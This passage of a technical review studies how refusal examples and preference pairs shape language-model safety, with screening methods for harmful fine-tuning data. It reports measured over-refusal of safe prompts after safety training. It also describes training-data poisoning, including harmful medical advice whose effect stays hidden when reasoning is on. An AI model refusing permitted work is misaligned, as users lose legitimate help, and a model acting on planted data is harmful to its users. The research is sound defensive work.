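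Testing a model with reasoning switched on could miss the effect of contaminated training data. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, replaced correct medical advice in training data with subtly harmful advice, in steps from 0% to 100%. When Qwen3.5-9B answered without reasoning first, its behavior worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. With reasoning switched on, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share exceeded three quarters, and the change became visible at 90%.

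Most of these experiments used small datasets with harmful shares of 10% or more. Only 1% of the developer's pool is harmful, but that is 10,000 prompts, far more than the few hundred in the experiments. Because the researchers mostly kept the dataset size fixed, their results don't show whether the share or the number of harmful examples matters more.

### Screening prompts

The developer could screen the pool with the classifier trained with the PU risk, or use an older PU approach, reliable-negative selection, to look for prompts that are almost certainly harmless. In reliable-negative selection, the developer first trains a classifier that treats every unlabeled prompt as harmless, then keeps the unlabeled prompts it scores as least likely to be harmful. An ordinary classifier trained on the labeled harmful prompts and these reliable negatives can then sort the rest. Using only the reliable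 negatives as general data would exclude most of the hidden harmful prompts, but also most of the borderline harmless ones.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Sample Selection Approach to Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, point out that this approach fails with large neural networks, which memorize the whole pool as negative. Networks learn common patterns before they memorize exceptions, so the researchers instead pick out, partway through training, the unlabeled items that the network still scores as very unlikely to be negative, and treat them as positives.

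The accuracy of the selection depends on when it is made. On photographs, most of the selected items were true positives after 50 passes through the data, but more negatives were included after 200. The selected items are also unrepresentative, because they are the most obvious positives. Xu and colleagues therefore use them only in the part of the PU risk that penalizes missed positives. Using them in the subtracted correction would make the estimated risk far too low.

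Fang and colleagues' detector, VLMGuard, needs no labeled harmful prompts for its main training step. It works as follows:

1. Run each prompt through a language model and record the model's internal state at the last token, in one chosen layer.
2. Subtract the average state. Because nearly all prompts are harmless, they end up near zero, and malicious prompts tend to lie further away.
3. Find the few directions in which the states vary most, and score each prompt by how far it lies along them.
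4. Provisionally call prompts above a threshold malicious and the rest harmless, and train a small classifier on this division.

With f for a prompt's state, μ for the average, v₁ to v_k for the chosen directions and λⱼ for the singular value of direction j, which measures the variation along it, the score is

(1/k) · Σ λⱼ · ⟨f − μ, vⱼ⟩².

Fang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with a single direction and no weighting, malicious prompts score higher on average than harmless ones by roughly (1 − π)Δ² − C. Here Δ is the distance between the two classes' average states and C is a constant. The result does not guarantee a gap when the classes are close together, as they may be for subtle requests. The final classifier is needed because style also affects the score. Translating harmless prompts into another language and back raised their scores, but the classifier still separated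 them well from malicious prompts.

In a pool of 1,281 prompts with 0.5% malicious, the threshold flagged 20, of which 5 were malicious, and missed one. These provisional labels were good enough to train a useful classifier. On another benchmark, Fang and colleagues measured its catch rate at several false-positive rates. Applied to the running example, those rates would give:

| Screen | Harmful prompts left | Harmless prompts discarded | Refusal rate of an ideal imitator |
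|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0 | 23% |
| 33% caught, 0.1% false positives | 6,700 | 990 | 31% |
| 74.5% caught, 1% false positives | 2,550 | 9,900 | 54% |
| 95% caught, 10.8% false positives | 500 | 107,000 | 86% |

The measured rates come from prompts with images and may not hold for text-only prompts. On one benchmark, VLMGuard's ranking score fell from 0.92 to 0.80 when it used a text-only model, though some of those prompts may be impossible to judge without the image. Fang and colleagues used 100 labeled prompts to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. The developer in the example already has enough verified prompts for this.

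### Screening whole training examples

Screening prompts alone doesn't show whether the recorded answer is harmful, so other methods examine the prompt and answer together. Choi and colleagues' filter, SAFT, applies nearly the same score as VLMGuard to fine-tuning examples and removes those above a threshold. When 30% of the examples were harmful, SAFT's best configuration caught only 59% of them, and 46% of its flags were wrong. But training on the filtered data reduced harmful answers from 40.9% to 29.6%, slightly below the 32.0% that the researchers got by removing exactly the examples labeled harmful.

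SAFT may also have removed examples that were labeled harmless but weakened safety. Some of the gain came from training on less data, since removing the same number of examples at random reduced harmful answers to 37.5%.

A successor, *DataShield* (2026), instead measures how strongly each example pushes the model toward compliance. It builds on the observation that models fine-tuned on harmless data can still recognize harmful prompts, even though they comply with them more often. It needs a few reference safety examples.

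Hu and colleagues' GradShield estimates the effect of training on each example more directly. For one harmful test prompt, let S be the model's preference for beginning its answer with "I", which often starts a refusal, over "Sure". With L for the training loss on an example, and leaving aside adjustments by the optimizer, the example's score is

∇L · ∇S.

A training step moves the model in the direction that lowers L. A positive score means that this step also lowers S, which makes compliance more likely. GradShield removes the examples that score above a cutoff, retrains the model and tests its safety. If the model fails, the method adjusts the cutoff and tries again. Scoring the examples takes about as long as one pass of training.

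With 100 explicit harmful examples in the data, GradShield reduced the share of harmful test prompts that the model answered from 98% to 1%. Llama Guard reduced it to 7% and OpenAI's moderation filter to 75%. With the identity-changing examples, GradShield reduced the share from 75% to 1%, Llama Guard to 53% and the moderation filter to 29%. The two content filters did worse than GradShield on these examples because they contain little openly harmful text.

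These tests were fairly easy, because a harmful answer looks nothing like a dialogue summary. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) used a related method on a harder problem, distinguishing insecure code from closely matched secure code. The method's ranking score was as high as 0.865 in models that became broadly harmful after training on the insecure code, which is well short of perfect separation.

Screening results also depend on the model. An unrelated method with the same name, *DataShield* (2026), combines scores from several models because an example that seems low-risk for one model may still weaken another. A developer who changes the base model should therefore repeat any screen that relies on the model's internal states or gradients.

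### What to do with a doubtful example

A screen that catches 90% of hidden harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones produces 18,900 flags, of which 9,000 are correct. The developer could drop these prompts, reduce their weight in training, replace their answers with refusals or ask people to check them. In the calculation below, all the original answers comply and reviewers make no mistakes:

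| Treatment of flagged prompts | Refusal rate on harmful prompts | Effect on the 9,900 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | 75% | Lost |
| Reduce weight to 52% | 34% | About half their weight lost |
| Give all of them refusals | 92% | The model learns to refuse them |
| Check each one, then give harmful ones refusals | 92% | Kept |

Dropping examples is the simplest choice and usually loses little of value, because harmless prompts are plentiful. But it throws away harmful prompts that could have become refusal examples. Fang, Zhou and Chen compared removing unsafe examples with rewriting their answers, using safety prompts that a model had generated and answered itself. A filter flagged the unsafe answers. Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 6.0% of test prompts when the researchers left the flagged examples in, 5.0% when they removed them, and 0.6% when they rewrote the answers. For OLMo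 2, which was already much safer, all three rates were between 0.5% and 0.6%.

The comparison may overstate the benefit of rewriting. The researchers aimed for an even mix of rewritten and ordinary examples, even though fewer than 10% of the original answers were unsafe, so some of the improvement may come from giving difficult prompts more weight. Rewriting is also riskier in the developer's pool, where more than half the flagged prompts are harmless. If the pool contained 20,000 borderline harmless prompts, all the wrongly flagged prompts were among them, and every flagged prompt were given a refusal, a model that imitated its training data perfectly would learn to refuse about half of such borderline prompts.

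Reducing the weight of whole examples performs badly in the table. Each flagged prompt is weighted by its 52% chance of being harmless, so the 9,000 harmful ones keep about half their influence and still outweigh the 3,000 refusals. Reducing weights makes more sense when a screen's scores clearly separate likely harm from mild doubt.

Weights can also apply to parts of an answer. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, address harmful material inside otherwise useful examples, which filters for whole examples can miss. They compare the probability that a safe model gives each token, or piece of text, with the probability from a deliberately misaligned one. If q is the first probability divided by the second, and training stays only loosely tied to the reference models, their formula gives the token a weight of about

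min{1, 2q/(1 + q)}.

A token keeps its full weight if the safe and misaligned models assign it the same probability, and 18% of its weight if the safe model assigns it a tenth of the probability that the misaligned model does. The method requires the developer to build and run a misaligned model.

Human review gives the best result in the table but takes 18,900 checks. If reviewers can check only some of these prompts, they should start with the kinds that have few refusal examples. In the earlier example with two kinds of request, dropping the flagged prompts left a refusal rate of 18% for subtle requests. If reviewers confirmed the 3,060 subtle prompts that the screen caught and gave them refusals, that rate would rise to 78%. Doing the same for the 5,940 blatant prompts would raise the rate for blatant requests only from 98% to 99%. The developer can drop most flagged prompts with blatant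 wording and save reviewers' time for the subtle ones. The harmless prompts that reviewers find can go back into the general data as verified borderline examples.

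## What refusal examples and preference pairs reveal about harm

After screening the pool, the developer can turn the 3,000 harmful prompts into refusal examples for SFT or preference pairs for DPO. A comparison between the two usually changes the content of the answers, the type of label (absolute or relative), and the training loss all at once. Statistical theory is most useful for understanding the change in labels.

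### Three differences

The answer in a refusal example is always a refusal, but a preference pair for a prompt about poisons can contain a refusal and a recipe, two recipes, or two refusals, one more polite than the other.

A reviewer has confirmed that the prompt in a refusal example is harmful. This label is absolute, meaning it doesn't depend on any other item. The label on a preference pair is relative, because it only marks one answer as better than the other, and both may be harmful.

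The SFT loss raises the probability of the given answer, while the DPO loss only compares two answers. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* with a model that has three possible answers and a dataset with a single pair. The DPO loss reaches its minimum even if the model gives the preferred answer 10% of the time, the rejected answer never, and the third answer, which appears in no pair, 90% of the time. If the third answer is another recipe, the model is still unsafe. SFT would push the probability of the preferred answer toward 100%. In practice, DPO can make both answers in a pair less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement.

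Developers can vary the three separately, for example by running SFT on the preferred answers from a set of pairs, using refusals as the preferred answers in DPO, or adding absolute labels to pairs. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) applies the SFT and DPO losses to the same safer answers. SFT alone improved safety only a little, and DPO alone improved it but lowered text quality. The choice of loss therefore seems to matter, but the data also differed, because DPO used the original model's unsafe answers as well.

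### Learning a class from comparisons

Feng, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Binary Classification with Pairwise Confidence Comparisons*, studied how to train a classifier that judges single items when the only data are pairs in which one item is more likely to be positive. For safety data, the items are answers, the positives are harmful answers, and the item more likely to be positive is the answer a safety team would reject. Here π is the share of candidate answers that are harmful. This share has no fixed relation to the 1% of log prompts that are harmful, and it might be 50% for a model with little safety training and 5% for a cautious one.

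Feng and colleagues assume that the two items are independent and that no pair in the data ranks a negative above a positive. Three kinds of pair remain: two harmful answers, with probability π²; two harmless ones, with probability (1 − π)²; and a harmful answer ranked above a harmless one, with probability π(1 − π). These add up to 1 − π + π², so the harmful shares are

π / (1 − π + π²) among rejected answers, and

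π² / (1 − π + π²) among preferred answers.

At π = 0.5, 67% of the rejected answers and 33% of the preferred ones are harmful. At π = 0.05, the shares are 5.2% and 0.3%.

Breaking up the pairs therefore gives two unlabeled collections with different shares of positives. PU learning is the special case in which one collection contains only positives. Feng and colleagues derive a corrected risk much like the one for PU data. With E_rej and E_pref for averages over rejected and preferred answers, it is

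R = E_rej[loss(harmful) − π·loss(harmless)] + E_pref[loss(harmless) − (1 − π)·loss(harmful)].

Suppose a classifier flags 80% of harmful answers and 2% of harmless ones, and π is 0.5. It flags 54% of the rejected answers and 28% of the preferred ones. The rejected answers contribute 0.46 − 0.27 = 0.19 to the estimate, and the preferred answers contribute 0.28 − 0.36 = −0.08. The total is 0.11, which is the true error rate.

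The correction requires π, which cannot be determined from the pairs alone. If annotators discard every pair that arrives in the wrong order, they keep a share of 1 − π(1 − π). If they keep 95.25%, π is either 5% or 95%, and telling which requires outside knowledge.

Some learning is possible without π. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) shows that two such collections are enough to learn a ranking when the loss's two penalties always add up to a constant. With such losses, they are also enough to minimize the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates on the two classes. The cutoff that minimizes ordinary error remains unknown.

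Feng and colleagues showed the effect of a wrong cutoff in an experiment with handwritten digits. They trained linear classifiers using either the corrected risk or the simple approach of treating every higher-ranked item as positive. Both methods reached 91% accuracy when half of the digits were positive, but when 20% were, the simple approach fell to 75% and the corrected one reached 92%. The simple approach in effect flags an item when its probability of being positive exceeds π, the share of positives, and this cutoff minimizes ordinary error only if π is one half. The researchers gave every method the true π and simulated the comparisons by adding label noise at the rates their theory predicts, so the experiment did not test real annotators.

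### Why a small gap is expensive

Call the difference between the two harmful shares the gap. For any classifier,

(flag rate on rejected answers) − (flag rate on preferred answers) = gap × (catch rate − false-flag rate).

The classifier above has a catch rate of 80% and a false-flag rate of 2%, a difference of 78 points. At π = 0.5, the gap is one third and the flag rates on the two collections differ by 26 points. At π = 0.05, the gap is 0.05 and the flag rates differ by only 3.9 points. The developer can recover the 78 points by dividing by the gap, but when the gap is 0.05 this also multiplies sampling error by 20. Since sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, the number of pairs needed for a given precision grows roughly as one over the gap squared.

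In real safety pairs, the share of harmful answers can be only a little higher among rejected answers than among preferred ones, even when harmful answers are common. In the safety data for *Llama 2*, the preferred answer was safe and the rejected one harmful in 18% of pairs. Both answers were safe in 47% and both harmful in 35%. Therefore, 53% of rejected answers and 35% of preferred ones were harmful.

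| Data | Harmful share, first collection | Harmful share, second collection | Gap | Relative amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-unsafe pairs only | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Confirmed harmful prompts and the log pool | 100% | 1% | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| Unselected pairs, π = 0.5 | 67% | 33% | 0.33 | 9 |
| *Llama 2* safety pairs | 53% | 35% | 0.18 | 31 |
| Unselected pairs, π = 0.05 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 0.05 | 400 |

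The last column assumes equal sampling noise in every row. Measuring the example classifier's balanced error would take about 16, 43 and 170 times as many pairs in the last three rows, so the rule gives only an order of magnitude. The log-pool row concerns prompts rather than answers, unlike the other rows. It shows that refusal examples compared with general data give a nearly clean contrast between classes, as long as the confirmed prompts are representative.

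How much more data preference pairs need than absolute labels depends on which error the developer wants to reduce. Feng and colleagues' bound on average error does not include the gap. Its main terms are about three times those in Niu and colleagues' bound for absolute labels, so pairs would need about nine times as much data to match that bound at any π. But average error is a poor guide when harm is rare, as it was for the prompt classifier. A safety team usually wants missed harm to count as much as false flags, and a small gap then increases the data needed.

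Experiments also show that error rises as the shares of positives in two unlabeled collections get closer. *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier* (2018) reports that the error rate on handwritten digits was 2.3% when the collections were 90% and 10% positive, 3.0% at 80% and 20%, and 4.2% at 70% and 30%. On photographs it rose from 10.1% to 11.9%. The smallest of these gaps in the share of positives, 0.4, is more than twice the gap in the *Llama 2* data.

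### Two answers to the same prompt

Feng and colleagues' formulas need two changes before they describe preference data. Annotators who see a pair in the wrong order usually mark the other answer as better instead of discarding the pair. If they rank every pair correctly by class, the share of safe-unsafe pairs is 2π(1 − π), which at π = 0.05 is 9.5% instead of 5%. *Binary Classification with Confidence Difference* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) compared discarding wrongly ordered pairs with reversing them and found little difference in accuracy, possibly because reversed pairs no longer fit the distribution that the method assumes.

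The other change works in the opposite direction. Two answers to the same prompt are not independent, because some prompts nearly always draw harmful answers from a model and others never do. With p for the harmful share of answers to one prompt, the share of safe-unsafe pairs is

2π(1 − π) − 2·Var(p).

If half of the prompts always got harmful answers and the other half never did, the share of harmful answers (π) would be 0.5, but no pair would contain both a safe and a harmful answer. In the *Llama 2* data, 44% of answers were harmful. If the two answers in each pair had been independent, about 49% of pairs would have contained one of each, but only 18% did. The developers excluded pairs in which annotators preferred a harmful answer to a safe one, which may explain a little of the shortfall.

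The shared prompt also means that a preference pair shows which answer is better but not whether either is good enough. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the derivation of DPO, in which a term that depends only on the prompt cancels. Adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged.

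The *Llama 2* team tested what absolute labels add. They trained a reward model on pairs, then trained another with an extra loss term for whether each answer was safe:

| Kind of pair | Ranked correctly, pairs only | Ranked correctly, with safety labels |
|---|---|---|
| Safe preferred, harmful rejected | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Both safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Both harmful | 59.5% | 59.9% |

The safety labels hardly changed the rankings, but the share of harmful answers that scored below a fixed cutoff rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. This is what one would expect if training on pairs had already set the order of the answers but only loosely determined where their scores fell relative to the cutoff. The team did not report how many harmless answers scored below the cutoff in this test, so some of the gain could come from lower scores for all answers. Scores learned from pairs also have some meaning across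 prompts, since the same network scores every prompt and the team found that its reward models' scores agreed well with human ratings of single answers.

### Selecting safe-unsafe pairs

A developer who keeps only pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer raises the gap to 1, because every rejected answer is then harmful and every preferred one is safe. This identifies the class of every answer, but someone has to judge each answer on its own before the developer can select these pairs, so the extra information comes from those absolute labels.

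The labels add a lot of information. Among 10,000 pairs with the *Llama 2* proportions, 1,800 are safe-unsafe. Without labels to identify them, the 10,000 pairs provide about as much information about the class boundary as 320 safe-unsafe pairs, by the one-over-gap-squared rule.

Xu, Fu and colleagues tried this selection on a dataset with both kinds of label. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 on safe answers, then ran DPO. The model gave safe answers to 71.8% of test prompts after training on all pairs, 80.8% after the researchers removed pairs with two harmful answers, and 95.8% after they also removed pairs with two safe ones. The theory predicts this increase, but it is not the only explanation. In the pairs with two safe answers, the researchers had preferred the more helpful one, so removing those pairs also removed training in helpfulness. The helpfulness score fell from 2.46 to −2.86.

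Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, started from pairs that annotators had ranked by helpfulness. Their method drops a pair if both answers are harmful and reverses it if only the preferred answer is harmful. It also increases the separation that the loss demands between safe and harmful answers. They compared several treatments of the same dataset on XSTest, a benchmark with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which resemble harmful requests:

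| Pairs used for DPO | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts | Over-refusal on safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by helpfulness | 14.5% | 0% |
| Ranked by helpfulness, preferred answer safe | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| Ranked by harmlessness | 81.5% | 4% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

The second and last rows differ mainly in the reversed pairs, where the harmful answer was the more helpful one. Without those pairs, a model can rank every answer correctly by learning helpfulness alone. Safe-unsafe pairs are therefore informative about harm only if other differences between the answers don't predict the ranking equally well.

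Length is one such difference. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that a safe answer may be brief and a harmful one detailed. A model could then learn to prefer short answers. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes excluding pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. But it also describes choosing pairs by the largest difference on a safety scale from 1 to 5, which does not guarantee that the two answers fall on opposite sides of a policy line.

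Selection also leaves out prompts. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) discards a prompt if none of the model's sampled answers is safe. Suppose a developer samples four answers per prompt. If the model complies half the time, the chance of getting at least one safe and one harmful answer is 88%. If it complies 90% of the time, the chance is 34%. The prompts that the model handles worst are therefore the least likely to enter the training set, which is the same kind of bias that a low labeling propensity causes. A developer can avoid it by writing a refusal for each of these prompts, as they would for a refusal example.

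### What pairs can teach that refusals cannot

A model should learn more than whether an answer is harmful or safe. An absolute label treats an insult and a working poison recipe alike, while a preference pair can rank one as worse. Pairs can also rank safe answers against each other. *BeaverTails* (2023) tells annotators to rank every harmful answer below every safe one, and a bare refusal below an answer with advice, facts or legal background. Ji and colleagues give a similar example, in which the safer answer declines to help and tries to persuade the user. A set of 20 refusal templates contains none of this information. However, the 56% accuracy on pairs of safe answers suggests that these finer distinctions are harder to learn.

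Comparisons can also remove the effect of annotators' different standards. Feng and colleagues describe three people judging the same two items. One calls both positive, another calls both negative, and the third calls only one positive, yet all three agree on which is more likely to be positive. For example, a strict reviewer may call both a general explanation of lock-picking and a detailed guide harmful, and a lenient one may accept both, but they would probably agree that the guide is riskier. The developer can use that judgment without first deciding how much detail the policy allows.

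This advantage mostly disappears when one of the answers is a refusal. Choosing between a refusal and the explanation means deciding whether the model should answer at all, so the strict reviewer would prefer the refusal and the lenient one the explanation. The most useful pairs for teaching a model when to refuse are therefore the ones that depend most on an absolute standard.

Comparisons contain mistakes too. Wang, Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of pairs in real preference datasets are noisy. If annotators reverse a share η of safe-unsafe pairs, the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2η, so about 2.8 times as much data is needed when η is 20% and 25 times as much when it is 40%. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because the *Llama 2* annotators agreed more often when the answers were clearly different.

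Asking annotators how much the answers differ is a compromise. Wang, Feng and colleagues show that a classifier can learn from the difference between two items' probabilities of being positive. A difference near 1 identifies a safe-unsafe pair, but a difference near 0 could mean two safe answers or two harmful ones, so the method still needs π.

### Predictions for refusal training

Combining the theory of comparisons with PU learning leads to three predictions about language models, which are derived here by analogy and are not published results.

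If most preference pairs contain two safe answers or two harmful ones, refusal examples should teach a model to refuse harmful requests better than the same number of pairs. A theory that treats alignment as divergence estimation leads to a similar conclusion through different reasoning. The advantage of refusal examples should be largest when the model that generates the pairs is very safe or very unsafe, because such a model rarely gives both a safe and a harmful answer to the same prompt.

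The advantage should shrink as the share of safe-unsafe pairs rises. It should be close to zero when every pair is safe-unsafe and the preferred answers are the same refusals that SFT would use. Any remaining difference would have to come from the loss or from the rejected answers. The results from Xu, Fu and colleagues fit this prediction, but they did not compare each set of pairs with training on refusals alone.

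Refusal data without harmless prompts for contrast should cause over-refusal. A model that refuses everything fits a set of refusal examples perfectly, and it ranks every preference pair correctly if the refusal is always the preferred answer. Ordinary general data rule out refusing everything, but they contain few borderline harmless prompts, so the model can still refuse those with little increase in training loss. The remedy for both forms of data is to include harmless prompts, either with helpful answers or with pairs in which compliance is preferred to refusal.

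The predictions could fail because a pretrained model, unlike a classifier trained from scratch, may already recognize harmful requests. If it does, a few hundred examples may be enough to make it refuse them, and the amount of class information would hardly matter. Pairs with two harmful answers may also do more damage than the theory predicts. They give a classifier no information, but DPO trains the model to favor one harmful answer over the other.

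A fair test would keep the prompts and preferred refusals fixed and vary only the share of rejected answers that are harmful, from none to all. The other rejected answers would be slightly worse refusals. SFT on the preferred refusals would be the baseline for every mixture. If DPO models refused harmful prompts equally often whatever the share, the presence of harmful rejected answers would not explain the difference between refusal data and preference pairs.

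## Experiments comparing refusal data with preference data

Each experiment below covers part of the fair test described above. Some change only what the pairs contain, others change only the loss, and a few add preference training after SFT. Those that change only the pairs test the predictions most directly, because the predictions concern information about which items are harmful.

### Alignment as divergence estimation

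Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) present the published theory closest to the previous section's argument in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*. They treat prompts with preferred answers as a sample from one distribution, D⁺, and those with rejected answers as a sample from another, D⁻. They show that several standard losses act as estimates of how far apart D⁺ and D⁻ are.

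Let r be the change that training makes to an answer's log-probability, multiplied by β:

r = β · log [ p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ].

DPO compares the r of two answers to the same prompt. The new loss that Haldar, Wang and colleagues propose, KLDO, averages over the two groups of answers separately:

−E_pref[r] + log E_rej[exp(r)].

The lowest value this loss can take is −KL(D⁺ ‖ D⁻), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Two existing losses, KTO and BCO, also treat each answer individually as good or bad. Haldar, Wang and colleagues show that KTO corresponds to the total variation distance and BCO to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. DPO corresponds to a different divergence.

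These measures connect directly to the harmful shares in the previous section. If answers differ only in whether they are harmful, the total variation distance between rejected and preferred answers is exactly the gap between their harmful shares. The other two measures follow from the same shares:

| Harmful share, preferred | Harmful share, rejected | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
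| 35% (*Llama 2* pairs) | 53% | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.37 | 1.76 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.98 | 0.64 | 4.50 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.998 | 0.69 | 6.89 |

Total variation cannot exceed 1 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed 0.69, so neither changes much once the pairs are fairly clean. DPO's divergence also flattens out when the distributions are far apart. KL has no upper limit. According to Paper Notes' summary of *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, this is the argument for using it on safety data, where preferred and rejected answers are very different.

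The theory also describes the model that an ideal training run would produce. Its probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a function of R, the answer's density among preferred answers divided by its density among rejected ones. The function never decreases as R increases, so answers that are relatively more common among the preferred ones gain probability. For KLDO and a single prompt, the function is R^(1/β).

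Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful prompt half the time, every harmless answer is a refusal, and β is 1. The trained model would then refuse 68% of the time with pairs in the *Llama 2* proportions, and 99% of the time with the shares in the second row. If β were 0.1 instead, the *Llama 2* proportions would give a refusal rate of 99.9%. An ideal learner can therefore still learn to refuse when the gap is small, but the difference is harder to detect in a limited sample, as the pairwise theory also implies.

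If every preferred answer is harmless and every rejected one is harmful, the KL divergence is infinite and the KLDO loss has no minimum, so training can lower the loss indefinitely. The result then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, which the theory does not cover.

### The theorem about compliance-refusal data

In compliance-refusal data, the preferred response is a refusal for harmful prompts and a helpful answer for safe ones. A model trained on these data therefore implicitly classifies prompts by safety. Haldar, Wang and colleagues prove that an ideally trained model gives the correct class a probability above one half with either compliance-refusal data or ordinary preference data. This probability is at least as high with compliance-refusal data.

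A simplified example, not from the paper, shows how the advantage can arise. Suppose a reference model refuses every prompt half the time, β is 1, and one answer in ten is in the wrong group. After KLDO training on compliance-refusal data, the model refuses 99% of harmful prompts and 1% of safe ones. Now suppose the data instead pairs each safe prompt with two helpful answers, one better written than the other. These pairs contain no refusals, so they don't train the model to refuse safe prompts less often. If it still refuses half of them, a refusal is weak evidence that it has recognized harm.

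Compliance-refusal data can therefore help in two ways. On harmful prompts, they guarantee a contrast between a safe and a harmful answer, which relates to the prediction about safe-unsafe pairs. On safe prompts, they supply the contrast that a set containing only refusals lacks, which relates to the prediction about over-refusal.

The theorem doesn't establish the size of the advantage or how many pairs a developer needs to obtain it. It also doesn't compare DPO with SFT, because both datasets consist of pairs.

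### Testing the two kinds of pairs

Haldar, Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of data on small open models. Paper Notes' summary gives these results:

| Model | Data | Separation of prompts | Overall robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Compliance-refusal | 9.19 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary preference | 3.34 | 60.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | Compliance-refusal | 5.75 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | Ordinary preference | 4.53 | 31.1 |

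The compliance-refusal result for Qwen is identical to the KLDO result elsewhere in the summary, so the researchers apparently used KLDO for both datasets. If so, the experiment changed the content of the pairs but kept the same loss, as a test of the data requires.

The robustness scores differ from refusal rates. The overall score seems to combine several tests after rescaling them, which can make moderate differences look very large. The Qwen model that scored 92.0 still gave in to 49.8% of the attacks in SALAD, a benchmark of harmful requests. In the same comparison, a DPO model scored only 5.6 overall, although it gave in to just 4.6% of the attacks in AdvBench. The results support the claim that compliance-refusal pairs made these models more robust, but comparing 92 with 61 exaggerates how safe the better model was.

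Separation is the Bhattacharyya distance between the model's internal representations of safe and harmful prompts. It is the negative logarithm of their overlap, which runs from 0 to 1, so less overlap means greater separation. For Qwen, the overlap was about 0.0001 with compliance-refusal data and 0.035 with ordinary preference data. Across models and losses, greater separation was associated with lower attack success on SALAD (correlation −0.82).

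Separation does not fully explain robustness, however. For Llama 3.2, separation rose only from 4.53 to 5.75 while the robustness score tripled. In the Qwen loss comparison, BCO separated the prompts more than KLDO did but was less robust overall. This mismatch is plausible given the earlier evidence that models separately represent harmfulness and the decision to refuse.

The experiment's results fit the prediction that models learn more about harm from contrasting pairs than from other pairs. They don't show which contrast matters more, because compliance-refusal data change the pairs for both safe and harmful prompts.

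### When both answers are refusals

The first prediction was that pairs with two safe answers would teach a model little about refusal. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) had already reported a worse result in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They started with two chat models that refused most unsafe prompts and sampled two answers to each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. They labeled refusals as preferred over other answers. When both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose the preferred one.

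For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. On the training prompts, DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The declines on held-out prompts were similar. The researchers were training only for refusal, so a tradeoff between safety and helpfulness does not explain the declines.

The cause was likelihood displacement, which can make both answers in a pair less likely. Razin and colleagues demonstrated it with single-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely.

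To see how this can happen, suppose a model scores each word by multiplying the word's vector by a vector for the current context. A DPO step moves the context vector in the direction

(vector for the preferred word) − (vector for the rejected word).

In an invented example, the first coordinate measures agreement and the second measures some aspect of style. "No" is (−2, 1), "Never" is (−3, 0) and "Yes" is (2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 1), which points partly toward agreement because "No" is the milder denial. A step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +3. The loss improves because the score of "No" falls less than that of "Never", but most of the probability goes to "Yes".

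For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score for how similar the two answers look to the model. Let H_pref and H_rej be the sums of the model's hidden states over the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

⟨H_pref, H_rej⟩ − ‖H_pref‖².

A higher score means more similar answers and, according to the theory, a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. The derivation assumes that training can adjust the hidden states directly, but the score also predicted displacement in experiments. When subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, were ranked by score, the order exactly matched their order by severity of displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

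In the refusal experiment, pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have the highest length-adjusted scores. Training on either type alone lowered refusal rates, as training on the full dataset had. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, DPO raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more than that lowered refusal rates again. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss also prevented the decline, though filtering raised refusal rates more.

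These cutoffs are consistent with the number of contrasting pairs. If 74.4% of the sampled Llama answers were refusals and more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, then fewer than 9% of the pairs contained one refusal and one compliant answer. A filter that keeps 5% of pairs can therefore select mainly contrasting ones, while a filter that keeps much more than 15% has to include many pairs in which both answers are of the same type.

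The results agree with the prediction about which pairs are useful, but PU theory does not explain the damage. Although a pair from a single class is uninformative to a classifier, it trains a language model to move probability away from one answer, and the loss does not specify where that probability should go.

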